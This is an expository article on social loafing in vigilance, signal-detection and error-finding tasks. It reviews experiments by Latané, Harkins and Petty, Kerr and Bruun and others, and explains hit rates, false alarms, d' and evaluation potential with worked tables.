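# Social loafing on vigilance, signal-detection and error-finding tasks

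## What social loafing is and how detection performance is measured

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when people's work is combined into a common result than when they work alone or side by side on separate work. Psychologists first studied it in physical tasks such as rope pulling and shouting, where reduced effort shows directly as a weaker pull or a quieter shout. It could also affect work in which several people share the job of noticing something, as when inspectors look for faulty goods or proofreaders check the same pages. Reduced effort is harder to see in these tasks because a missed error usually goes unnoticed unless someone else finds it later. Researchers therefore need to separate loss of effort from other causes of poor group performance, and to score detection by counting false reports as well as missed signals.

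### Lost effort and lost coordination

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named social loafing in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They started from an old result credited to Ringelmann, in which two people pulling on a rope exerted 93% of the sum of their individual pulls, three people 85%, and eight people 49%. They believed Ringelmann was a German psychologist who had never published the study. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, described the original 1913 article and identified Ringelmann as a French agricultural engineer who had gathered his data in the 1880s. Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, although he knew that motivation might play a part.

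His explanation is reasonable. People who pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions waste force even if each pulls as hard as possible. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the gap between what a group could produce and what it does produce process loss, and divided it into coordination loss and motivation loss. Only motivation loss is social loafing, and a group's total output doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

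Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, removed coordination from the comparison. They blindfolded 36 male students, one per session, and had each pull a rope alone while he believed that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were confederates who made occasional sounds of exertion, and one of them swayed the rope by an inch or two. The students pulled at about 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at about 85% when they believed they had two, with no further drop for larger imaginary groups. Because only one person was pulling, poor coordination could not explain the loss, so it had to come from the student himself.

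Latané and colleagues saw a weakness in this design. The men who were not supposed to be pulling stood and watched, so a student who believed he was pulling alone also believed he had the largest audience, and he may have pulled harder because of it. Their own second experiment kept the audience constant. Six male students at a time sat in a soundproofed room wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a 90-decibel recording of six people shouting on every trial, so that no one could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial, a taped voice announced who was to shout. On some trials, the experimenters switched one student's headphones to a different track, which told him that one other person or the whole group would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone. He then shouted by himself in what the literature calls a pseudogroup.

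In this experiment, real pairs produced 66% of the combined sound of their members' solo shouts, and real groups of six produced 36%. In pseudogroups, students shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. They reached 82% of their solo level when they believed there was one other person and 74% when they believed there were five. Since coordination could not affect a lone shouter, the pseudogroup loss measures loafing, and the rest of the loss in real groups comes from poor coordination. Latané and colleagues concluded that each accounted for about half of the loss. Loafing makes up 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs, but only 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six, or about 40%.

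They offered several reasons why people might shout less. The most relevant to later work concerns credit and blame. If a group of *n* people shares the reward for its total output equally, each member gets back only 1/*n* of what he adds. He can also slack off unnoticed, because nobody can pick out his contribution. Loafing is not inevitable, though. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues reviewed a series of field and vignette studies and report that people often work harder in groups than alone.

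Later experimenters usually compare a collective condition with a coactive one. Participants work in one another's presence in both, but in the collective condition they understand that the experimenter will combine their outputs into a single group result, while in the coactive condition each person's output stays separate. This design controls for the mere presence of other people, which can change how hard a person works and would confound a comparison between a group and someone working alone. If the experimenter also records each person's responses individually, whatever participants believe about pooling, coordination cannot distort the scores either. A difference between the conditions then reflects what people do when they think their own work cannot be identified in the group total.

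### Watching for rare signals

Pulling and shouting are what Steiner called maximizing tasks, in which success depends on doing as much as possible. Detection is mostly an optimizing task, in which success depends on matching a correct or best answer. A watcher who presses the button constantly will report every signal, but the reports will be useless because they don't separate signals from non-signals. More effort should still help, because a person who looks carefully should be right more often, but the experimenter can't measure effort by the quantity of output, as a sound-level meter allows with shouting.

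The standard laboratory version is the vigilance task, in which a person watches or listens over a long period for infrequent signals and reports each one. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies in 1948. In his best-known task, the observer watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Mackworth found that people detect fewer signals as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Later researchers have reproduced this result many times, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of this research. Mackworth could reduce or abolish the decrement with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

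People show the decrement even when they watch alone, so it is not itself loafing, but it makes loafing harder to identify. Members of a group might detect fewer signals than solitary watchers from the first minute, or they might start at the same level and decline faster. An average over the whole session would not distinguish these two patterns.

### Hits, false alarms and what they measure

A detection task has four possible outcomes. When a signal is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. When no signal is present, reporting one is a false alarm and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, *H*, is the number of hits divided by the number of signals. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions without a signal.

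Signal detection theory explains how the two rates are related. Each event gives the watcher some impression of how signal-like it was. Signals produce stronger impressions on average than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap, so the watcher has to choose how much evidence to require before reporting a signal. This threshold is called the response criterion, and making it stricter reduces both hits and false alarms. Performance also depends on sensitivity, a separate measure of the distance between the average impressions that signals and non-signals produce.

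Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for someone who cannot tell signals from non-signals and rises as the two become easier to tell apart. The criterion, *c*, is 0 when the watcher has no bias, positive when he is biased against reporting a signal and negative when he is biased towards reporting one. The formulas require impressions of signals and of non-signals each to follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. Otherwise, *d′* changes with the criterion and no longer measures sensitivity alone.

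Suppose a person working alone reports 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of non-signals. Then z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so *d′* is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and *c* is about 0.40. Now suppose the same person reports only 65% of signals in a group. The table shows three ways this could happen, using invented figures for a watch with 40 signals and 1,000 non-signals.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
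|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.80 | 0.050 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| In a group, discriminates less well | 0.65 | 0.050 | 2.03 | 0.63 | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| In a group, reports less readily | 0.65 | 0.018 | 2.48 | 0.86 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| In a group, stops watching 19% of the time | 0.65 | 0.041 | 2.13 | 0.68 | 14 | 41 | 55 |

The hit rate is the same in all the group rows. In the first group row, the false-alarm rate is unchanged and sensitivity falls, as one would expect of someone who is looking less carefully. The value of *c* also rises, although this person requires exactly as much evidence as before. This happens because *c* measures distance from the neutral point midway between the two averages, and that point moves when the averages get closer together. A change in *c* alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has become more cautious.

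In the next row, hits and false alarms both fall, while sensitivity barely changes. This person can detect signals as well as before but is more reluctant to report them, perhaps because a partner can handle the doubtful cases. Whether this is social loafing is debatable. The group misses more signals, but a stricter criterion takes no less attention than a lenient one, so the fall in hits is not evidence of reduced effort.

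A study that reports only hits, or only total errors, cannot show whether its participants were paying less attention or were more reluctant to report signals. In the example, the reluctant watcher misses six more signals than the person working alone but makes barely half as many errors in total, because non-signals vastly outnumber signals and the drop in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. With 100 signals and 100 non-signals, the totals would be 25 errors for the person working alone, 40 for the watcher who discriminates less well and about 37 for the reluctant one, so the last two would be hard to tell apart.

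Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to report faults rather than less able to see them. An employer can address this reluctance by asking inspectors to report anything doubtful. If an inspector had stopped paying attention, the same request would do little except add false alarms.

### Where the measures mislead

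In the last row of the table, a person watches as well as ever for most of the session but makes no response for about a fifth of it, because of daydreaming or looking away. This may be the most natural picture of loafing on a watch. It produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so the formulas give a moderate loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the person was watching. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are difficult to tell apart from a real loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

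A second difficulty arises when false alarms are very rare, as they are in most vigilance experiments. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that if a watcher makes almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion cannot visibly reduce them. Suppose the true false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 over a session with 500 non-signals. The experimenter will most likely count zero both times. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers commonly replace a rate of zero with a small fixed value, which will be the same before and after. The whole fall in hits then appears as a fall in *d′*.

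This problem underlies a long dispute about the vigilance decrement. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different task, attributed it to lower sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses were artifacts of the false-alarm floor. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in a few words for other animals, which were easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they analysed all the responses together, but when they compared the targets with only the confusable words, the decline disappeared and the shift in criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate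 accept that such artifacts occur but consider a wholesale rejection of sensitivity loss unwarranted. That seems the fairer reading, since some of the studies that found a loss had plenty of false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to design tasks that produce more false alarms. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson recommended weaker signals and a false-alarm rate above 2%. Critics have objected that real watchkeepers make few false alarms, and that a task altered to produce more of them may no longer be a vigilance task. Many researchers have gone on counting detections, and the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* still finds an overreliance on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times. An experiment on loafing should at least report hits and false alarms separately for each person and each condition, so that readers can check whether the false alarms fell along with the hits.

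## Harkins and Petty's experiments on difficulty and duplicated effort

A member of a group might work less hard because nobody can tell what he contributed, or because he thinks the others will succeed without him. Shouting experiments don't separate these reasons well, since someone shouting in a group is both anonymous and surrounded by people doing the same thing. Harkins and Petty tried to separate them in *Effects of task difficulty and task uniqueness on social loafing* (1982). Experiment 1 varied the difficulty of an idea-generation task, and Experiment 3 used a signal-detection task and varied whether the watchers duplicated one another's work. Shepperd (1993) discussed both experiments in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, a review of why people hold back effort when they pool their work.

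### A harder task

The students in Experiment 1 listed as many uses as they could for an object. Some had a knife, which has many possible uses, and others had a detached doorknob, which has few. They worked either alone, where the experimenters could identify each person's list, or in a nine-person collective, where individual contributions were anonymous. Harkins and Petty reasoned that students with the doorknob, the harder object, would work hard even when anonymous because they would see their ideas as needed, since the others were unlikely to think of the same ones.

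The students listed more uses for the knife than for the doorknob. They listed fewer uses for the knife when they were anonymous, which is the usual loafing result, but anonymity made no difference for the doorknob.

One objection is that the doorknob scores had no room to fall, a problem psychologists call a floor effect. If almost nobody can think of more than a few uses for a doorknob, students who loaf and students who try will produce similar lists, and the experiment won't detect the loafing. Shepperd raises this possibility in a footnote and considers Harkins and Petty's argument against it compelling. Independent figures also count against it. Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, had students list uses for difficult objects (a doorknob or a burned-out light bulb) and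 easy ones (a kitchen knife or a shoebox). The students averaged 10.7 uses for the easy objects and 6.3 for the difficult ones, which leaves room for a lower score from someone who loafs.

If the result is not a floor effect, anonymity alone does not make people loaf, because anonymous students with the doorknob worked as hard as identifiable ones. It is less clear that they kept working because they felt needed. A hard problem can also be more interesting or satisfying to solve, and Shepperd notes that difficulty may raise both the value of doing well and the sense that one's contribution matters. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving every member of the collective a different object, so that nobody could duplicate anyone else's ideas. People given a knife should then work as hard as those given a doorknob if feeling needed explains the effort, whereas those with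 the doorknob should still work harder if the challenge explains it.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to detection. Someone listing uses for a knife can always add another by trying harder, so reduced effort shows in the score. But someone watching for bright, obvious signals may catch nearly all of them with half their attention, in which case the score wouldn't reveal loafing. With fainter signals, a lapse in attention would be more likely to cause a miss, so more loafing might show even if the difficulty made people try harder. Very faint signals could also reduce effort, since Shepperd suggests that people may try less when they believe a task is too hard. To test any of this, an experimenter has to compare anonymous and identifiable watchers at each level of difficulty. Comparing easy signals with faint ones would not measure loafing, because sensitivity falls with fainter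 signals however hard people look.

### The same quadrant or separate ones

For the detection task in Experiment 3, participants watched a television screen divided into four quadrants. Half believed they were watching the same quadrant as three other people, and the rest believed each person had a different quadrant. Harkins and Petty also told some participants that their individual responses were identifiable and others that their responses were anonymous. They then counted each participant's errors.

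People made more errors in only one of the four combinations, when they were anonymous and believed that three others were watching the same quadrant. Anonymous people with their own quadrant made few errors, and so did identifiable people, whichever quadrant the others were watching.

These results are direct evidence that people can loaf on a task of watching and reporting, and they narrow down the motive. Anonymous people could hide equally well whether or not others covered the same area, but they loafed only when their work was duplicated. Identifiable people kept up their performance even when three others covered the same area, so duplication alone did not cause loafing. The results suggest that an organisation that pools people's reports could encourage careful watching by giving each person a separate area.

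However, separate quadrants may have increased effort partly by making it possible to evaluate individuals, and not only by making people feel needed. If only one person was watching the top left quadrant, the experimenter could trace a missed signal there to that person even without names on the reports, which would be impossible if four people were watching it. Participants who realized this would have had good reason to watch carefully, even if they felt no special responsibility to the group. A 1985 experiment by Harkins and Jackson gives further reason to suspect that evaluation played a part. As Shepperd describes it, people who thought that each participant was listing uses for a different object worked no harder when identifiable than anonymous people did, apparently because nobody could compare their lists. If having a task of one's own were always enough to sustain effort, both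 groups should have worked hard.

The error count is also hard to interpret as a measure of attention. It combines misses and false alarms in a single total, so it does not show whether participants who anonymously watched a shared quadrant saw less or only reported less readily. It also does not show whether they were careless from the start or tired sooner.

### When one member's success is enough

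Dispensability is the sense that one's own effort is not needed because another member's success is enough. In Harkins and Petty's detection task, duplication led to more errors only when people were anonymous. In *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, Kerr and Bruun (1983) tested whether fully identifiable people would reduce their effort, and varied the rule that turned individual performances into a group score.

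They used three rules for combining members' contributions into a group score. An additive task sums the contributions, as in rope pulling. A conjunctive task gives the group the score of its weakest member, and a disjunctive task gives it the score of its best member. In their first experiment, 189 undergraduates of high or low ability worked in groups of two, four or eight. Shepperd describes the task as blowing air, and participants believed they were better or worse at it than their partners.

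The more able participants tried harder under the disjunctive rule than under the conjunctive rule, while the less able did the opposite. Dispensability predicts this pattern because a weak member can do little to change the result when only the best score counts, and a strong member's extra effort is wasted when only the worst score counts. A general difference in motivation between strong and weak performers could not produce this reversal.

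Group size made no difference in that experiment, and Kerr and Bruun attributed this to a flaw in the procedure. They removed the flaw in a second experiment with 73 participants, and effort declined as groups became larger on both conjunctive and disjunctive tasks. Everyone was identifiable at every group size, so Kerr and Bruun called the decline a free-rider effect and distinguished it from social loafing. A third experiment, with 108 participants, examined how members learn from performance feedback that their efforts are dispensable, and its results were broadly consistent with the others. Later writers have kept the distinction. Abele (2008), for example, lists the inability to identify contributions and the belief that they are dispensable as separate reasons for reduced effort.

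Finding errors is much like a disjunctive task. If two people proofread a page and either one marks a misspelling, the editor can correct it, and a second mark adds nothing. One person's extra care therefore improves the pooled result only for errors that everyone else misses. If *k* other people each find a proportion *q* of the errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss a given error is (1 − *q*)^*k*. If one more checker raises his hit rate by checking more carefully, the group's hit rate rises by that increase multiplied by (1 − *q*)^*k*.

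The table gives the gain to the group, in percentage points, when one checker raises his own hit rate by 10 points.

| Others checking the same material | Each of them finds 80% | Each of them finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 2 | 6 |
| Three | 0.08 | 2.2 |

A checker with three good colleagues has almost no reason to try harder if he cares only about what the group finds. People often miss the same inconspicuous errors, so the real gains from extra effort are probably larger than the table suggests, but the pattern should hold. The same pattern can explain the effects of both of Harkins and Petty's manipulations. Giving checkers separate areas puts each of them in the top row, where all of his extra effort counts. Harder material lowers everyone else's success rate, which moves him to the right-hand column. On this account, difficulty should reduce loafing only when people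 duplicate one another's work, because both columns are the same in the top row.

The comparison with a disjunctive task does not hold for false alarms. If the group acts on every report, one member's correct silence cannot cancel another's false report, so false alarms accumulate as checkers are added. Each person can rely on colleagues to catch errors but not to undo his false reports. He therefore has a reason to look less carefully. He also has a reason to leave doubtful cases to someone else, which would show as a stricter criterion.

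Kerr and Bruun's results imply that identifying each person's work may not remove every reason to slacken. Yet in Harkins and Petty's detection task, identifiable people made few errors even when three others were watching the same quadrant. Physical discomfort may explain part of the difference, because blowing air hard is unpleasant in a way that watching a quadrant is not. Participants' beliefs about the scoring could matter more. Under Kerr and Bruun's rules, surplus effort had no effect on the group's score. But a watcher in Harkins and Petty's task who thought the experimenters would add up everyone's errors would have believed that each of his misses counted against the group, even if a colleague had caught the same signal. For him, duplicated watching would have been closer to an additive task than a disjunctive one. Although Kerr and Bruun's task involved no detection, practical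 checking resembles their disjunctive condition more closely in this respect, because an error usually counts as found if anyone finds it.

People's expectations of their colleagues should also matter, because a checker's own work becomes less dispensable if he thinks his partner is careless. Williams and Karau tested this idea in three experiments published in 1991, which Shepperd summarises. People who expected a co-worker to perform poorly worked harder to compensate, provided they cared about the group's result. In a 1983 study using an air-pumping task, however, Kerr found that people reduced their effort when a capable partner appeared to be leaving the work to them, apparently to avoid being exploited. They did not do so when someone beside them did equally little but was working separately, so they were not just copying their partner. A partner who contributes little can therefore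 raise or lower effort. The difference may depend on whether people think he is unable or unwilling to do better, and on how much they value the outcome.

Watchers who cannot talk to their colleagues have to guess how much those colleagues are doing. *Effort And Performance* reports an experiment with tasks of varying difficulty. People who shared an outcome but could not communicate put in significantly less effort than people deciding alone. Groups whose members could interact did better than individuals, and as well as their best member would have done alone.

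Shepperd's more basic criticism of this research is that no study up to 1993 had varied the dispensability of a contribution while holding its value constant. People told that their work duplicates others' may think it will not change whether the group succeeds, or they may think it will bring the group less benefit, and the experiments do not separate these beliefs. He recommends keeping the value of the outcome fixed and varying only how likely a person's effort is to help secure it. In a detection task, an experimenter could offer every group the same bonus, then tell some watchers that their partner finds 40% of signals and others that their partner finds 80%.

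### An attempt to extend the findings

Barefoot and colleagues reached apparently different conclusions from Harkins and Petty. They ran seven studies with a panel of 100 paid undergraduates who attended weekly sessions and worked mostly at computer terminals. Their abstract reports that the size of the loafing effect did not vary with task difficulty, and that the effect did not depend on perceived redundancy, the sense that one's effort duplicates other people's. Most analyses included about 90 students. None of the seven tasks was a vigilance task.

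They tested difficulty by adapting Harkins and Petty's task. Each student listed uses for two easy objects in one session and two difficult objects in another. In each session, the student worked on one object alone and on the other as a group member. Difficulty strongly affected the number of uses listed, but it did not change the gap between working alone and in a group.

That result is weak evidence about whether difficulty removes loafing, because there was no reliable overall loafing to remove. In the first session, students listed slightly more uses as group members (8.5) than alone (8.2), and in the second they listed fewer (8.0 against 9.3). They spent about 10% less time on the task in an anonymous group than alone, but slightly more time with their regular group. Barefoot and colleagues found an overall effect on the number of uses only after combining these sessions with two later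 ones, in which the students aimed for creative ideas. The effect was small, at 7.4 uses in a group against 7.7 alone.

Each student worked under both conditions, which increased statistical power because differences in fluency between students did not blur the comparison. But a change in the size of a loafing effect is often harder to detect than the effect itself. If difficulty halves the gap between working alone and working in a group, the average gap across easy and difficult tasks is three-quarters of the easy-task gap, while the change is only half of it. The estimate of the change also has about twice the sampling error. Detecting the change would therefore take roughly nine times as many participants as detecting the average gap with the same reliability. If difficulty abolished loafing completely, as in Harkins and Petty's experiment, the two would be equally easy to detect, but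 Barefoot and colleagues could not reliably detect the average gap in this study either. Group size may have contributed, since their groups had three members while Harkins and Petty's had nine.

Harkins and Petty's other test of difficulty had students memorize lists of word pairs and then supply the second word of each pair when they saw the first. The students made about twice as many errors on the difficult lists, but again there was no clear loafing effect, so the experiment couldn't show whether difficulty changes loafing. Each student also did all the individual work in one session and all the group work in another, so practice or boredom could have affected the comparison.

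The evidence on redundancy comes from an anagrams task, in which students made as many shorter words as they could from the letters of a longer one. Students loafed in the original version, finding an average of 14.0 words in a group compared with 15.6 alone, and working for 550 seconds compared with 651. Barefoot and colleagues suspected that group members had felt their work was redundant, so in a revised version they told each member that nobody else in the group had the same word. The time gap shrank from 100 seconds to 29, or from about 15% to 6%, but remained statistically significant. The gap in words found was no longer significant.

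These figures are closer to Harkins and Petty's result than the abstract suggests. Barefoot and colleagues say in their summary that redundancy increased the difference between individual and group effort, and that some loafing remained after they removed the redundancy. Their evidence therefore contradicts the idea that people loaf only when their work is redundant, but redundancy could still be an important cause.

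Even that reading is uncertain, because they did not assign students at random to the two versions. Everyone did the revised version later, with different words, and half could also earn a bonus. The time gap had already narrowed before the instructions changed, from 112 seconds in the first session to 88 in the second. It then fell to 35 and 20 seconds in the two revised sessions. The new instructions may explain much of the drop between the second and third sessions, but some of it could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

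In the anagrams task, students loafed by giving up sooner in a group, though they found words at about the same rate in both conditions. A watcher usually cannot stop early, because someone else decides when the watch ends. If he wants to stop, he has to stay in his seat and let his attention wander, which the experimenter can observe only through his errors.

In Barefoot and colleagues' closest experiment to a detection task, pairs of students counted tones. They wore headphones and heard rapid series of six to twelve tones, which seemed to come from the left, the right or the middle. On some trials, one student counted the middle tones and those on one side while the other took off his headphones. On others, both students counted. They showed their answers by holding up fingers, so each person's count was visible. The students were more accurate when effort was duplicated, with counts off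 by an average of 0.32 tones when they worked with a partner and 0.43 when they worked alone.

The pattern changed when each student counted one set of tones alone and shared another with his partner. One counted the left tones, the other counted the right tones, and both counted the middle tones. The average error was 0.42 for the tones a student counted alone and 0.53 for the shared ones. Barefoot and colleagues suggest that people with limited attention give more of it to their individual task. This may be a more realistic form of loafing than idleness, since checkers often have their own work to do. However, the shared tones were always in the middle, where they may have been harder to count while students also listened for tones on one side. An experiment in which students sometimes shared the side tones instead could rule this out.

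## How the chance of being evaluated changes detection

Being identifiable was enough to keep people careful in Harkins and Petty's detection task, even when others duplicated their work. Over the next two decades, Harkins and several colleagues argued that people work harder when someone can judge how well they have done, and that putting a name on their work matters only because it makes that judgement possible. This possibility, called evaluation potential, exists when someone, who may be the worker, can compare the output with a standard.

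### An output and a standard

Seitchik and Harkins (2014), in *The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance*, define evaluation as a judgement of the quality or amount of a person's output. An evaluator has to know that output and have a criterion to compare it with. The criterion can be social (such as the average of earlier participants), objective (such as a perfect score) or personal (such as the person's own previous result).

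Suppose four people each count the signals on a screen and drop an unsigned slip with their count into a box. The experimenter knows how many signals there were but can't tell whose slip is whose. Each watcher knows their own count but not the right answer or anyone else's count. Only the experimenter can judge the group's total, and nobody can judge any one person's work. On Harkins's account, this is why people loaf when they pool their work. An experimenter can test the account by giving the missing information to only one possible evaluator.

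Early evidence seemed to show that making individuals identifiable was enough by itself to eliminate loafing. Shepperd describes a 1981 experiment in which Williams, Harkins and Latané again used pseudogroups and found that people shouted less when they thought others were shouting with them. The experimenters then gave each person a microphone and explained that they could measure individual loudness on every trial, and the difference disappeared.

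Harkins and Jackson's 1985 experiment changed this interpretation because identifying people's lists made no difference when nobody could compare them. The same problem can arise in detection. A supervisor who receives signed inspection reports but doesn't know how many faults each batch contained can't judge how well each inspector did.

In 1987 Harkins separated the effect of evaluation from that of other people's presence by having people work alone or together, with or without the possibility of evaluation. The design combined research on loafing with research on social facilitation, which studies how the presence of others affects performance. The two had developed separately. If people who work alone and know that nobody will judge their results do as badly as anonymous group members, the lack of evaluation can explain the poor performance without reference to the group. In 1989 Harkins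 and Szymanski cited this work and another 1987 study as suggesting that people loaf because neither the experimenter, nor their co-workers, nor they themselves can evaluate what they produce.

The effect of other people's presence is harder to separate from that of evaluation. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016), in *Social Facilitation*, review more than a century of research in which the presence of others improved performance on simple tasks and impaired it on complex ones. They conclude that psychologists are no closer to isolating the process behind these effects than they were 100 years ago. Part of the difficulty is that another person in the room is also a possible judge, so comparing a pair of watchers with a solitary watcher mixes the effects of company with those of evaluation.

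The evaluator doesn't need authority. In a chapter for *Social Influence*, edited by Forgas and Williams, Harkins reports that possible evaluation by a low-status co-worker had the same effect as possible evaluation by the experimenter. This counts against the idea that participants worked harder only to satisfy the person in charge. Two checkers who see each other's results might therefore keep each other careful, as long as each knows the material well enough to judge the other's results.

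### Judging one's own performance

If it doesn't matter who the evaluator is, people should also work hard when only they can judge their results. Szymanski and Harkins tested this in 1987 with a brainstorming task. As Shepperd describes it, they varied whether participants believed the experimenter could evaluate them, and told half of them that they would learn the average performance of the previous term's participants. Participants produced more when they thought the experimenter could evaluate them. They also produced more when they expected to be able to evaluate themselves, even if they believed their contributions were anonymous.

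In 1988, Harkins and Szymanski extended this finding to a vigilance task, using an objective standard instead of a social one. Some participants could compare their own count of the signals with the true number, but they had to keep count throughout the watch. According to Harkins (2000), in *The potency of the potential for experimenter and self-evaluation in motivating vigilance*, they were motivated enough to do this and performed as well as participants the experimenter could evaluate.

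This is good evidence for Harkins's account, because the only thing these participants could gain from watching carefully was a favourable opinion of their own performance. It is also hard to explain by dispensability, the idea that people slacken because others can do the job without them. Learning the true number of signals does not make a person's work more necessary to the group, so on that explanation it should have made little difference.

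People know less about their own output in a detection task than in a brainstorming task. Seitchik and Harkins note that people who list uses for an object can accurately estimate how many they have produced, so they need no feedback. A watcher knows how many signals he has reported, but not how many of those reports were correct or how many signals he missed. If he misses five signals and makes five false alarms, the number he reports will equal the true number of signals, although he has made ten errors.

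A count can be very misleading, as shown by the invented figures used earlier to compare hit rates and sensitivity for a watch with 40 signals and 1,000 non-signals.

| | Signals missed | False alarms | Count | Excess over the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 50 | 82 | 42 |
| In a group, discriminates less well | 14 | 50 | 76 | 36 |
| In a group, reports less readily | 14 | 18 | 44 | 4 |
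| In a group, stops watching 19% of the time | 14 | 41 | 67 | 27 |

The person working alone misses the fewest signals but has the least accurate count. If people judged themselves by how close their count was to the true number, the watcher who stops looking for about a fifth of the session would think he had done better than the person working alone. The watcher who reports less readily has the most accurate count, so people who judged themselves this way would learn to require more evidence before reporting a signal. An experimenter who scored people by the same measure would also rank the person working alone last, even though that person misses the fewest signals.

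The problem is much smaller when false alarms are rare, as they are in most vigilance experiments. If none of these people made any, their counts would be 32 for the person working alone and 26 for each of the others, and the true number of signals would be a fair standard. Proofreaders or inspectors who often mark things that are not wrong would need to learn which of their reports were correct and which signals they had missed, because the true number would be a poor standard for them.

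### The limits of a private standard

In these experiments, self-evaluation worked as well as evaluation by the experimenter. Harkins later found that it worked less well when participants had a demanding goal (in an experiment with White and Utman, published in 2000) or when the task made self-evaluation more laborious.

Seitchik and Harkins describe the first experiment, in which participants had ten minutes to list uses for a knife. The experimenters asked some of them to do their best. They told others that people could produce 40 uses, a difficult number to reach, and either asked them to aim for it or mentioned it only as something that might interest them. Half the participants in each condition believed that the experimenter could evaluate their lists.

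In 2014 Seitchik and Harkins repeated this design with 187 students, allowing 12 minutes for the task. They excluded 16 of the students from the analysis. They mainly wanted to know whether a preliminary word puzzle containing words such as "win" and "succeed" would increase effort. The table below gives the average number of uses only for students whose puzzle contained neutral words.

| | Asked to do their best | Told of 40 uses for interest | Asked to reach 40 uses |
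|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, experimenter could evaluate | 31.3 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| 2000, experimenter could not evaluate | 19.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| 2014, experimenter could evaluate | 27.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 2014, experimenter could not evaluate | 15.5 | 27.7 | 30.6 |

The first column shows the usual loafing effect. Anonymous people who were simply doing their best listed 38% fewer uses in 2000 and 44% fewer in 2014. Most of that gap disappeared when they learned that listing 40 was possible, even if nobody asked them to aim for it. A figure that lets people judge their own lists can therefore have most of the effect of an outside evaluator.

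When the target was high, self-evaluation did not raise output as much as evaluation by the experimenter. With a target of 40 uses, people the experimenters could evaluate came close in 2000 and averaged about 36 in 2014, while anonymous people stopped at about 31 or 32. In a second experiment with 111 students, Seitchik and Harkins raised the target to 45. Among students given the neutral puzzle, those the experimenter could evaluate averaged 37.2 uses and the anonymous ones 29.8. With a target of 28, the two groups did not differ reliably. Self-evaluation seems to have brought people up to about 30 uses whether the target was 28, 40 or 45, which suggests that they wanted to know they had done reasonably well and had little interest in excelling.

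The samples were too small to show that self-evaluation and experimenter evaluation are equally effective. The 2014 study had about 14 students in each condition, so the margin of error for comparing two conditions was roughly seven uses. The anonymous students who were told about the 40 uses as a matter of interest listed almost exactly as many as those doing their best for an evaluator, but the true difference could have been half as large as the loafing effect. The same caution applies to any claim that two groups of watchers performed equally well.

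The 2014 experiment also used a broad definition of loafing. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, and anonymous students put their sheets in an envelope with other people's. They were told that nobody on the research team would know how many uses each of them had listed, but not that they were contributing to a group score. The experiment therefore tests what happens when nobody else can evaluate a person, which Harkins considers the cause of loafing. The anonymous students listed far fewer uses, even though nobody else's list could make their own unnecessary. This supports Harkins in one respect, since it shows that losing the chance of evaluation can reduce effort even when a person's work is not dispensable.

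Harkins used the vigilance task to test the second condition, in which self-evaluation took more work. He doubled the number of signals, so people who wanted to compare their count with the true number had to keep track of twice as many. They now performed worse than people the experimenter could evaluate. Harkins concluded that people are less willing to make an effort for self-evaluation than for possible evaluation by an experimenter, at least on simple tasks such as vigilance and listing uses.

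Doubling the number of signals makes counting harder, but watchers also have to respond twice as often, and they have reason to report doubtful events more readily because signals are more common. These changes can't explain the result if both groups watched for the larger number of signals. But counting could have interfered with watching. Someone trying to remember whether the last signal was the thirty-first or the thirty-second may miss the next one, however willing he is to make the effort. This would explain the poorer performance only if those evaluating themselves needed to count and the others didn't.

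An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some watchers a device that counts their reports. If watchers who evaluate themselves then did as well as those the experimenter can evaluate, the burden of counting would explain the original difference. To find out whether that burden reduces willingness or takes up attention, the experimenter could also ask the watchers he can evaluate to keep a mental count. Their detection should get worse if counting interferes with watching, but not if they are just more willing to put up with the counting.

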